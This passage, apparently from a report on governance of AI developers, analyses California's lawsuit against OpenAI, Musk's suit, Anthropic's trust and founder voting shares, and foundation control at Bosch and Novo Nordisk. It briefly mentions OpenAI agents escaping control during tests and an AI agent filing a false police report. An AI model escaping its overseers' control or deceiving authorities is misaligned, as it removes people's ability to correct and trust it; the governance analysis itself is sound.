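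Naming the Foundation as a defendant is also awkward, because the attorney general is supposed to protect its charitable assets but is asking for penalties it would have to pay. A large judgment against OpenAI Group would reduce the value of the Foundation's shares too. But if he had left the Foundation out, its directors could have treated the failure as the operator's problem, even though the Foundation's own committee is responsible for overseeing safety.

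The court issued no ruling in the first week of the case. Bonta defended the lawsuit in his newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

### Private enforcement

In Musk v. Altman, Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose without waiting for an attorney general. He had helped found and fund OpenAI, and claimed that its leaders had betrayed the purpose for which he gave the money. He also named California Attorney General Bonta in the suit. According to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025), Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from the case, citing the Eleventh Amendment, which protects states from many lawsuits in federal court.

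One difficulty for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was standing, the rule that a person must have a sufficient stake in a dispute to bring it to court. A current director can usually sue over a breach of a charity's duties, but Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018. Donors generally give up control of their gifts, so he had to argue that his came with conditions he could enforce. If courts accepted such arguments too easily, any large donor could use an old gift to interfere with a charity, but if they never did, a charity could break its promises whenever the attorney general was unwilling to act. The case went to trial in 2026 despite doubts about standing, and Musk lost.

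Musk also had his own reasons to want OpenAI to fail, since he owns a competitor. OpenAI countersued in April 2025, calling his offer for the nonprofit a "fake takeover bid" meant to disrupt its future. A year later, it asked both attorneys general to act against him. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said Musk's conduct threatened resources meant for the public good. OpenAI was appealing to the same officials as its critics, on much the same grounds.

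Even so, the suit was useful to people who had no part in it. It produced Zico Kolter's testimony about the safety committee's work, and evidence about directors' outside business interests that critics have since sent to Bonta. A rival that can afford to take a case to trial can uncover facts that an attorney general has not obtained or has not published. But the public cannot rely on a rival to seek a remedy that serves the mission.

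Other private groups are now trying a legal approach that does not depend on OpenAI's charitable status. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Their lawyers include Tyler Whitmer, who had campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents at several companies, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police.

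This suit is broader than Musk's, but standing may be a problem here too. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, and they cannot collect the civil penalties that Bonta is seeking. A nonprofit worried about a future catastrophe may struggle to show that it has already lost anything.

### Limits of relying on elected officials

California benefits financially from the companies its attorney general is supposed to police. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90 per cent of the American total, and that half of it was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn a multibillion-dollar budget deficit into a surplus. The state's agreement with OpenAI reflects this interest by repeatedly mentioning jobs and tax revenue. Attorney General Rob Bonta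 also listed the company's promise to stay in California among the concessions he had won, although that does nothing for humanity as a whole.

The lawsuit is good evidence that this dependence has not captured Bonta, who sued one of the state's most valuable companies about a year after reaching a deal with it. A successor might be more lenient. OpenAI cannot cancel the agreement alone, but a future attorney general could agree to end it or never enforce it. Other states offer some protection against that, and can sue OpenAI over harms to users whether or not it has a charitable parent. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman personally over such harms in June 2026, calling it the first such suit by a state, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. By November at least eight states were suing over similar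 harms, the Associated Press reports.

An attorney general's office consists mainly of lawyers, and Bonta's depended on OpenAI to find out how often the company had lost control of its agents. His office could hire experts, but they would still need OpenAI's logs, test results and access to its employees. If the agreement let the state send independent engineers to inspect OpenAI's test environments at the Foundation's expense, the office could check the company's account without going to court.

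Attorneys general also tend to act after harm has occurred. California sued six months after OpenAI's staff saw the first warning signs. Regular meetings with executives were supposed to give the state timely information about the company's operations, but it is not publicly known whether anyone mentioned the warning signs at these meetings. A duty to report every escape promptly would have given the state a chance to ask questions before OpenAI restarted its tests.

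The attorneys general had their greatest influence before the restructuring, when OpenAI needed them not to object. Only companies with a charitable parent face this constraint. Bonta said in September that he was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, and he can sue any developer that breaks consumer law. But charity law gives him no power over Anthropic's trust, which the company and some of its shareholders enforce. Google and Meta have no charitable parent either, so they could reorganise their AI businesses without giving him 21 days' notice.

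## Anthropic's division of votes among trust, founders and shareholders

Anthropic's mission body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), not a charitable parent. The LTBT is a purpose trust that elects a majority of the company's directors but has no claim on its profits. In the trust's early years, critics worried mainly that investors could abolish it. In November 2026, Anthropic listed on Nasdaq and gave its seven co-founders just over half the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. Investors now need the founders' support to win those votes, and the trust may be unable to win a board vote against the founders.

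### The trust's original design

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it promised five trustees with no financial stake in the company and with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026.

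The trust holds Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number it could elect was to rise over time and as Anthropic raised more money, reaching a majority within four years. Anthropic argued that a young company often works best with few people to consult, and that checks matter more once its products affect many people. Anthropic also created a board seat for recent investors to fill.

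The company based the design on the economic idea of externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with Anthropic over terms, but the public cannot charge it for the risk of a catastrophe. As a public benefit corporation, the company may weigh that risk against profit, but without the trust its directors would answer only to shareholders. Anthropic therefore wanted most of them to answer to the trust as well. The trustees' job was to make sure, for example, that executives had good reason to test new models for catastrophic risks and did not simply try to be first to market. Anthropic did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary business.

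This gave the trust the right to make appointments and required the company to notify it of certain actions that could significantly alter the business. The announcement did not mention a veto. The OpenAI Foundation has more power in that respect because it can block a sale of OpenAI Group or a change to its mission.

Most changes to the trust would need the trustees' agreement, but Anthropic also included an override that would let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without that agreement. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic justified the override by saying that people rarely get such an arrangement right on the first attempt. In an early critique, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that the company had not published the details. Outsiders therefore could not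 tell whether the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

### The trust's majority and its present members

The trust's early appointments included Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent. Stein-Perlman welcomed his appointment in a later note to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, but suspected from the timing that it was behind schedule. The trust later appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

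On 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, and that the trust's appointees now made up a majority. This was more than a year before the deadline. But Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics who has followed the trust, found it hard to identify the fourth appointee on the seven-member board. He first inferred it was Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official who had joined in February, but later thought Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder. If so, the trust's first majority depended on a founder. Kreps left the board on 22 May, which reduced the trust's appointees to three out of six.

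Shah now chairs the trust, and press reports name Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, as other trustees. Kingston counted only these three in mid-2026. Anthropic still intends the trust to have five members, and it is unclear who, if anyone, holds the other two places.

Stein-Perlman worried that the trust had lost its two AI safety experts without replacing them. Kingston thought the remaining trustees could represent concerns about foreign policy and economic disruption well, but were less suited to judging whether people might lose control of AI systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's prospectus for his blog thezvi, similarly called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

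Technical expertise matters less for the trustees than it would if they had to approve each model. Their main task is to choose directors, and a former central banker may be a good judge of who can withstand pressure. But Anthropic created the trust to deal with extreme events, and trustees who cannot assess a technical warning themselves may not know when to replace a director who has ignored one.

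### Five classes of stock

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus in June 2026, saying this gave it the option to go public, and published a version on 26 October. On 18 November it set the price at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 range it had announced eight days earlier. Trading began the next day. According to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*, the offering consisted of 980 million shares worth $81.34 billion. The co-founders sold about 24 million of these, and the company issued the rest. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or about $1.5 trillion counting options and other shares it had promised.

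Public investors bought Class A stock, one of five classes. The table combines the account of the filing given in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* with Mowshowitz's reading. "General votes" are votes on matters put to shareholders as a whole, including elections for the directors the trust does not choose.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share; together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
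| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on limited matters, almost entirely in proportion to shares pledged to charity | None |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds the only share | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon, and a public benefit fund | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes Class T directors; generally no other votes | None |

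Class N shares generally become Class A shares when sold to an unrelated buyer, so a partner can get the full market price without ever voting. Amazon's Class N shares make up 14.6 per cent of the company's stock. Seven companies, including Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the listing. Anthropic has pledged at least 5 per cent of its stock to the public benefit fund.

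Because so much of the stock has no vote, the new investors' voting power is nearly in proportion to their money. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each co-founder has about 240 million Class A shares after the sale, or 3.2 per cent of the class, which implies a total of roughly 7.5 billion. The 980 million shares in the offering are therefore about 13 per cent of Class A and carry about 6.5 per cent of general votes, compared with about 7.4 per cent of the company's outstanding stock. A bloc of that size could matter a great deal in an ordinary company with scattered owners, but at Anthropic it cannot decide a general vote if the founders' share goes the other way.

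### Founder LLC and its 50.1 per cent

Founder LLC, which holds the Class F share, has seven members: chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

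Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the founders' Class F share adjusts to carry 50.1 per cent of the votes at stake, so issuing more Class A stock does not dilute it. If Class A has 7.5 billion votes, the Class F share has about 7.53 billion.

The founders can also vote their own Class A shares, which together carry about 11 per cent of general votes. If all seven agree, they have about 61 per cent of the votes, although they own only about 13 per cent of the stock. They can vote their Class A shares differently from the Class F share, so a founder who is overruled inside Founder LLC can still vote those shares against the other six.

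Some decisions within Founder LLC need more than a simple majority. If there is a quorum but no majority, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a dispute among the founders can let ordinary shareholders decide the outcome. Suppose one founder has left and the remaining six split evenly over a shareholder proposal. If Class A votes 60 per cent in favour and 40 per cent against, the Class F votes divide the same way, and the proposal passes by 60 to 40.

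According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a founder can lose membership in Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying or selling too many shares, and the other members can remove a founder for cause. If there are fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

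Five of the seven members would have to leave before the transition began. With three members remaining, any two could direct just over half the general votes. The Straits Times reports that a founder's successor counts towards the minimum, so the arrangement could outlast the founders. How long it lasts therefore depends as much on how easily the founders can install successors as on how long they stay.

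The founders' promise to give 80 per cent of their wealth to charity may have little effect on their power. The Class F share does not depend on how much stock they own, unless they sell enough to lose their membership. Dario Amodei can also vote more than 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving. A donor can therefore give away the financial value of shares and still vote them.

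When the Class F share ends, the employees' Class E shares end with it. Class A holders will then decide general votes and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The trust will keep its right to appoint directors as long as the Class T share remains. Anthropic will divide its board into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to The Standard. Companies once widely used this method against hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to win elections over several years to replace the board. At Anthropic, the trust's board majority would be the greater obstacle, because even a buyer of every Class A share could elect only a minority of directors.

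### Who fills the seven board seats

Reports of the filing differ on how many directors the trust elects. The Straits Times reported in September that the trust would elect four, and that holders of Class A and Class F stock would elect Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and one other. In November, La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reported that the trust elects three directors by itself and nominates a fourth, who cannot join or leave the board without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders will probably control that committee.

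The accounts are consistent if the disputed seat is formally one of the trust's but has this extra condition. Anthropic's wording, that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" these directors, allows for an exception. Mowshowitz also describes one of the trust's seats as "trickier". The November account is later and more specific, so the best reading is that the trust fills three seats freely, the founders' votes fill three, and neither side can appoint or remove the seventh director alone.

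| Situation | If the trust filled four seats freely | If the seventh seat needs the committee's consent |
|---|---|---|
| The trust's directors and the founders' directors disagree | The trust's side wins 4–3 | The vote is 3–3, and the seventh director decides |
| The seventh director sides with the founders | The founders' side wins 4–3 until the trust replaces the director | The founders' side wins 4–3, and the committee can block a replacement |
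| The seventh seat is empty | The trust fills it | The vote is 3–3 until the trust and the committee agree on a candidate |

A tied vote defeats any proposal before the board. A tie would protect the chief executive from dismissal, but it could also stop the founders from selling the company. Because executives run the business from day to day, deadlock would usually benefit them.

The nominating committee, which can obstruct the trust's formal majority, does not have to be independent. Because the trust can elect a majority of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and is exempt from that requirement. The Standard reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the committee.

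Suppose the trustees believe that Anthropic is about to release a dangerous model. They cannot stop the release or dismiss the chief executive, but they can put their case to the directors. If the trustees' three appointees freely agree, one more vote can stop the release. If one of the three refuses, the trustees can replace that director, though the model may be on sale before they finish. If the seventh director refuses, the trustees need help from a committee that includes one of the company's founders.

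Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told La Nación that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority" if they disagree with the directors. Even directors whom the trust can remove have to use their own judgement rather than act as its delegates. The trust's power therefore depends heavily on choosing people who will act before a dispute becomes urgent.

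### Overriding or abolishing the trust

A press report in September 2026 put the threshold for removing the trust at 85 per cent of voting power. If that figure is also in the final prospectus and includes the founders' special votes, the main groups would have the following voting strength before any Class E votes.

| Group voting to remove the trust | Share of votes | Enough to reach 85%? |
|---|---|---|
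| Founder LLC | 50.1% | No |
| Founder LLC and the founders' own Class A shares | About 61% | No |
| Every Class A shareholder, without Founder LLC | 49.9% | No |
| Founder LLC and 70% of Class A votes | 85% | Yes |

Founder LLC would still need 34.9 percentage points, about 70 per cent of Class A's 49.9, which gives the figure in the last row. The founders already own about 22 per cent of Class A, so they would need roughly another 48 per cent of the class, or about three-fifths of the shares they don't own. Nobody could reach the threshold without the founders, but holders of slightly more than 30 per cent of Class A could save the trust.

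The employees' Class E votes could make removal easier. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which suggests that this is one of the special matters on which Class E votes. It is less clear how that fits with an 85 per cent threshold. For employees to bring the founders to 85 per cent through Class E alone, Class E would need about 61 per cent of all votes, assuming it reduced the weight of the other classes proportionately. Employees could also supply some of the missing votes through their Class A shares. If those votes are not enough, the threshold must be lower or the founders and employees must have a separate route.

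The weighting of Class E favours employees who give more away. Someone who has pledged most of their shares to charity has less personal reason to oppose a costly safety decision. The weighting therefore partly answers the *Amoral Drift* argument that staff with valuable equity will push a company towards profit, but it doesn't address staff loyalty to the company's leaders. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to get their chief executive back in 2023, whereas on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's founders and employees could overrule the trust by voting.

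These arrangements also address Stein-Perlman's original worry about investors. Partners such as Google and Amazon now hold stock that generally has no votes, and public investors cannot abolish the trust on their own if the 85 per cent rule applies. The trust is better protected against capture by outsiders, though the risk that insiders will capture it has grown.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust disappears and someone not bound by the trust's mission takes control of the Class T stock. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but there would no longer be an independent body that could replace them for neglecting that duty. The power to replace directors is the more valuable protection, because the board of a public benefit corporation has wide discretion in weighing the interests it must balance.

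### What the trust has influenced

The clearest evidence of the trust's influence is its choice of directors. Two of the directors who joined in 2026, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's new safety and risk committee. It is unclear whether this committee can halt a model's release, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can, or only advise the full board.

Anthropic has made some costly decisions for safety reasons. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a restricted group of users, and it has chosen not to develop image and video generators so that it can devote more computing power to research and safety. These decisions are evidence that the company will give up some revenue, but no public account credits them to the trustees or to directors acting under pressure from them, so they are not evidence that the trust works.

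The trustees' financial independence does not extend to the directors they choose. Hastings holds 9,410 Anthropic shares, worth about $780,000 at the offering price, and a donor-advised fund he established expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more. His own shares are unlikely to sway a billionaire, and he could not keep the fund's profits, but after spending years assembling a charitable fund, he may care how well it performs. A rule against trustees owning shares also provides less protection than it appears to if the people who decide on releases may own them.

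### Why Anthropic wanted founder control

Anthropic justifies the Class F share by saying that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that all seven previously worked at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei wrote most of the company's charter of principles. During OpenAI's crisis in 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. The later changes strengthen that assurance, because the trust would now need more than its three freely chosen directors to dismiss the chief executive, but they also make it harder for the trust to dismiss one who deserves it.

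Founder control was a late addition. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had not held extra votes before, and that the new votes would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. The next month, the company asked existing shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The trust already kept public investors from electing a majority of directors. The Class F share adds protection for the other board seats and for shareholder proposals, and gives the founders power that the original design did not.

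There is a reasonable argument for such power. A listed company faces daily pressure from its share price, and investors who dislike a product delay can unite behind a shareholder proposal or a rival board candidate. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic said in its prospectus that the structure could hinder unwanted mergers, takeover offers and attempts to remove directors. Seven people who must form a majority are also a stronger check on a chief executive than a single founder who holds all the votes, as Musk does at SpaceX.

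Safety advocates have reason to want a further check, because people can do harm through poor judgement as well as greed. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as the Class F share lasts, with the trust taking over only when enough of them leave. He thinks the filing understates both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company believes it will lose to rivals otherwise. He notes that the company will not slow its progress alone. Founders who sincerely hold these views might reject a delay that independent trustees would support.

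Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told La Nación that people in Silicon Valley often believe that what they are building is good for humanity, and that someone surrounded by that belief might not ask the right questions about what counts as a public benefit. Trustees from other fields could ask those questions, but under the present structure they cannot turn them into decisions without persuading at least one director whom they did not choose by themselves.

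### What investors gave up

In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat to represent its newer investors. After the listing, the founders have enough votes to decide the election of every director the trust does not choose, so no seat belongs to investors alone. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objected that public shareholders would have "zero voice" in running the company and would have to trust the founders to do the right thing. Anthropic warned buyers that they could not change the result of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

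"Zero voice" is a slight overstatement. Class A votes can settle a deadlock among the founders, would count in a vote on removing the trust, and will decide general matters after the Class F share ends. But these situations are exceptional, and investors who simply want a different strategy or lower executive pay cannot impose it. The Straits Times cites Meta as an example of what can go wrong. Meta resisted shareholder activists over children's safety for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter. Those shareholders wanted more caution than the company's leaders did, so removing their influence would not have helped safety.

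Anthropic's legal form could also have reduced demand for its shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the stock less because the company must balance their interests with humanity's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compared the share structure with those of other founders' companies and the New York Times, whose investors have also accepted limited votes. Anthropic sold more shares than it first planned, at a higher price, and the first trade was at $111.50, 34 per cent above the offering price. Weak votes therefore did not prevent a successful sale, but the sale is not evidence that investors approve of them, since many may have bought because revenue was growing quickly.

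Suppliers may have more influence than the new shareholders, even without votes. Anthropic has committed to spend about $900 billion, mostly on computing. This includes at least $110 billion to Amazon, about $121 billion to Google, and up to $120.5 billion to a subsidiary of Musk's SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic. Amazon and Google also own Class N stock. If one of these companies withheld computing power, the directors would have to respond regardless of who had elected them. Anthropic is less exposed than OpenAI was in 2023, because it has several suppliers and held almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

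The division of votes cannot protect Anthropic from the state, because neither the founders nor the trust could overrule a valid government order. In early 2026, the US Department of War suggested that it could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

Gadinis expects regular financial reports and investors' questions after the listing to reveal more about how Anthropic handles AI safety, and thinks this pressure could matter as much as the formal structure. The listing also made it easier for shareholders to sue over how the board balances interests. They now need a stake of $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at the offering price, down from about $19 billion at Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion.

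## Foundation control at Bosch and Novo Nordisk

Bosch, a German company that makes car parts, power tools and household appliances, has separated voting rights from financial ownership since 1964, much as Anthropic does with its trust. At Novo Nordisk, a Danish company that sells medicines for diabetes and obesity, a foundation controls most of the votes while other investors own most of the shares. The Collective Intelligence Project cites both companies as precedents for AI developers. Both companies came under commercial pressure in 2025, and Novo Nordisk's foundation responded by replacing most of the board.

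### How Bosch separates votes from money

Bosch's largest owner cannot vote. Bosch's *Corporate profile 2026* and the more detailed account by Cools and Bueken (2025) in *Steward Ownership and Other Hybrid Group Structures* give the following division.

| Holder | Share of capital | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charitable foundation | 94% | None |
| ERBO II, a nonprofit set up by the founder's descendants | 5% | None |
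| Bosch itself | 1% | None |
| Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, the voting trust | 0.01% | 93% |
| Bosch family | 0.001% | 7% |

The Bosch family used to own about 7.4 per cent of the company's capital. In December 2020 it announced that it would give this stake to two nonprofits, except for a very small share that carries its votes, according to Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH*.

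The foundation's shares entitle it to preferential dividends, but it has no say in their size. In 2025 it provided €195 million for projects in health, education and global affairs. Bosch spent €7.9 billion on research and development that year, about 40 times as much.

Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* explains that the foundation, as a charity, does not engage in corporate activity. The split lets it work for the common good without calling the company's business practices into question. But the foundation cannot restrain the business, because it has no votes. The trust that does have votes is responsible for keeping Bosch in existence and financially independent. Copying this arrangement at an AI developer would leave nobody with both a duty to the public and the power to act on it, unless the drafters gave the voting trust a different purpose.

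### The ten people who cast the votes

The Industrietreuhand is legally a limited partnership with ten partners, and people call it a trust because of how German tax law treats it. According to a list that Bosch published before the membership last changed, the partners included the company's chief executive, Stefan Hartung, and his deputy, Christian Fischer. Six others sat on Bosch's supervisory board, which oversees the executives. One of them, Stefan Asenkerschbaumer, chaired both that board and the partners' meetings. The remaining two partners were neither Bosch executives nor members of its supervisory board.

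Internal capture is therefore a greater danger at Bosch than external capture. The two most senior executives help cast the votes that are meant to hold them to account. They are a minority of the trust's partners, and employee representatives hold ten of the twenty seats on the supervisory board, so the executives could not easily take control of Bosch alone. But the same few people sit on several bodies. Christof Bosch, the family's spokesman, is a partner in the trust, a member of the supervisory board and a trustee of the charitable foundation.

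Partners cannot sell their voting shares or leave them to their children, according to Purpose, a group that promotes this kind of ownership. The shares pass to the next partners. Renate Köcher, who runs an opinion research institute, left after nine years when her term ended in March 2025. Her successor was Gerd Chrzanowski, who runs the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. He left after one year. Bosch said both sides had agreed on his departure to avoid potential conflicts of interest, because its business and the Schwarz Group's increasingly overlapped. Alexander Birken, who chairs the supervisory board of the Otto Group, replaced him in April 2026.

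In its announcements, Bosch named the successors without saying who had chosen them. If the partners choose, the chief executive has a say in selecting the people who will judge him.

Bosch's profit margin fell to 2 per cent in 2025 (Pal, 2026, *Bosch Reports €91 Billion in Sales for 2025, Profits Under Pressure*). The company had set aside €2.7 billion for restructuring tied to job cuts, mainly in its car parts division and in Germany. At a listed company with dispersed shareholders, a margin that low might attract a hostile bidder, but no bidder can buy Bosch's votes. The structure did not protect employees from the job cuts, which are compatible with the trust's duty to keep the company going.

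### The three layers at Novo Nordisk

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all of Novo Holdings, an investment company, and elects its directors. Novo Holdings controls two listed companies. It has 28.1 per cent of the shares and 77.3 per cent of the votes in Novo Nordisk, and 25.5 per cent of the shares and 63.4 per cent of the votes in Novonesis, which makes enzymes and microorganisms.

Control of Novo Nordisk depends on two classes of shares. Only Novo Holdings owns A shares, which carry ten times as many votes as the B shares that trade on the stock market. According to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*, A shares made up 24.07 per cent of the capital in November 2024, which gave them about 76 per cent of the votes. Novo Holdings also owns B shares, which give it further votes.

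The foundation could keep a majority of the votes with a much smaller stake. At ten votes a share, it would need A shares amounting to just over one-eleventh of the capital, about 9.1 per cent. But Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Ownership* sets a minimum of 25.5 per cent of the capital in each company, so the foundation always has a large financial interest in the decisions it controls. The foundation's articles also forbid it to sell the A shares.

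The foundation's two purposes are to give the companies a stable basis for their commercial and research work and to support scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Unlike Bosch's foundation, it has both the votes and the money. It tries to limit the resulting conflicts through its ownership principles, under which it nominates only two directors to each company's board, supports a majority of independent directors, and wants a chair who is independent of the foundation. Otherwise, the foundation's chair and vice chair exert influence by meeting the companies' chairs several times a year.

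### How the foundation replaced the board in 2025

During 2025 Novo Nordisk's share of the world market for diabetes treatment fell from 33.7 to 30.1 per cent. On 16 May the company's board announced that it would replace the chief executive. According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025*, the decision followed talks between the leaders of the company's and the foundation's boards, and the foundation supported it. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, joined the company's board as an observer and planned to stand for election in 2026.

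The two boards then disagreed about who should sit on the company's board. Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk's Board of Directors* reports that the directors wanted to add selected skills while preserving continuity, but the foundation wanted more extensive changes. On 21 October the company called a special meeting of shareholders. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that its chair Helge Lund, its vice chair and five other directors would not stand for election, so seven of the board's twelve members were leaving. The five who stayed were four employee representatives and Kasim Kutay, whom the company did not class as independent.

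The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) published its own candidates the same day, including Sørensen for chair. Shareholders elected him on 14 November. The foundation's holding company had more than three-quarters of the votes, so the other shareholders, who owned almost 72 per cent of the company, could not have stopped his election even if they had all voted together.

OpenAI's nonprofit board also had clear legal power in 2023, but it had to reinstate the chief executive it dismissed. The Novo Nordisk Foundation was better prepared, with candidates for chair and vice chair ready when the dispute became public and the outgoing directors remaining in office for another 24 days. The foundation's opponents also had less leverage. Novo Nordisk made an operating profit of about 128 billion Danish kroner in 2025, so it did not need investors' money to survive, and unhappy shareholders could only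 sell their shares to someone else.

However, the foundation used its power to restore growth, not to hold the company back. It said it wanted to be closer to the board's discussions because of the company's difficulties in the market. Investors who disliked the method could still share the aim. The episode is good evidence that a foundation can remove directors who disagree with it, but it provides little evidence about whether a foundation would try to block a profitable product to protect the public, or would succeed if it tried.

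The intervention also weakened the separation between the mission body and the operator, because Sørensen now leads both. He gave up the chair of Novo Holdings but continued to chair the foundation. If his plan for the company goes badly, the foundation's directors will have to judge their own chair's work.

The foundation acknowledges that this breaks the group's governance principles. It says Sørensen will serve for no more than two to three years, to help the new management and find a chair for the 2030s. The foundation is more candid about the overlap than OpenAI, which treats having dual-board directors as normal. But the foundation set the time limit itself and controls the votes, so nobody else can enforce the limit.

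### What the record of foundation-owned companies can prove

Bosch and Novo Nordisk may not be typical, but Sanders (2025), a legal scholar, cites broader research in *Steward-Ownership*. She says studies of Danish foundation-owned companies have found them economically successful over the long term, sustainable, and good at keeping their employees. These findings are evidence against the fear that a company without ordinary owners will decay, but they do not establish that foundation ownership caused the success.

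One reason for doubt is that founders tend to give foundations companies that have already succeeded, so companies that fail early rarely become foundation-owned. Robert Bosch started his workshop in 1886, and the charitable foundation became the majority owner 78 years later.

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 1,000 companies start in the same year and 100 are still in business after 30 years. The owners of 20 of these give their companies to foundations. Half of the foundation-owned companies and half of the other 80 then last another 30 years. Ten of the 20 foundation-owned companies survive, or 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent of the original 1,000. Foundation ownership appears to make survival ten times as likely, though it has no effect in this example. A fair study would compare the 20 with the other 80, matched by size, industry and profits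 at the time of the gift.

The definition of survival can also favour foundations. If researchers count an acquired company as gone, owners who are not allowed to sell will seem unusually good at keeping companies alive. An ordinary company might disappear from the data because it did so well that a rival paid a high price for it.

Profit comparisons have a similar problem, because a company's industry can affect its profits far more than its owner does. In 2025 the operating margin was 41 per cent at Novo Nordisk, 21 per cent at Novonesis, which the same foundation controls, and 2 per cent at Bosch. In a small country, one very profitable drug company could raise the average for all foundation-owned businesses. Staff may likewise be loyal because the founder treated employees well long before giving the company away.

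A foundation that is barred from selling its shares plausibly has reason to be careful with money. It cannot escape the consequences of reckless borrowing, so it should prefer low debt and large reserves. But a company can protect its own solvency and still sell something dangerous if the damage falls on other people. Even a study proving that foundation-owned companies take fewer financial risks would not show whether they are less likely to harm others, which is the question that matters most for AI.

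### What carries over to AI developers

Established industrial companies can pay for much of their growth themselves. Bosch, for example, had €48.4 billion of equity at the end of 2025. Its founder owned the business until he died in 1942, so he could decide its future structure without bargaining with many investors. Founders of AI developers usually sell large stakes early because training models costs so much. The Collective Intelligence Project warns that a company that waits too long to create a trust may be unable to do so without upsetting powerful stakeholders.

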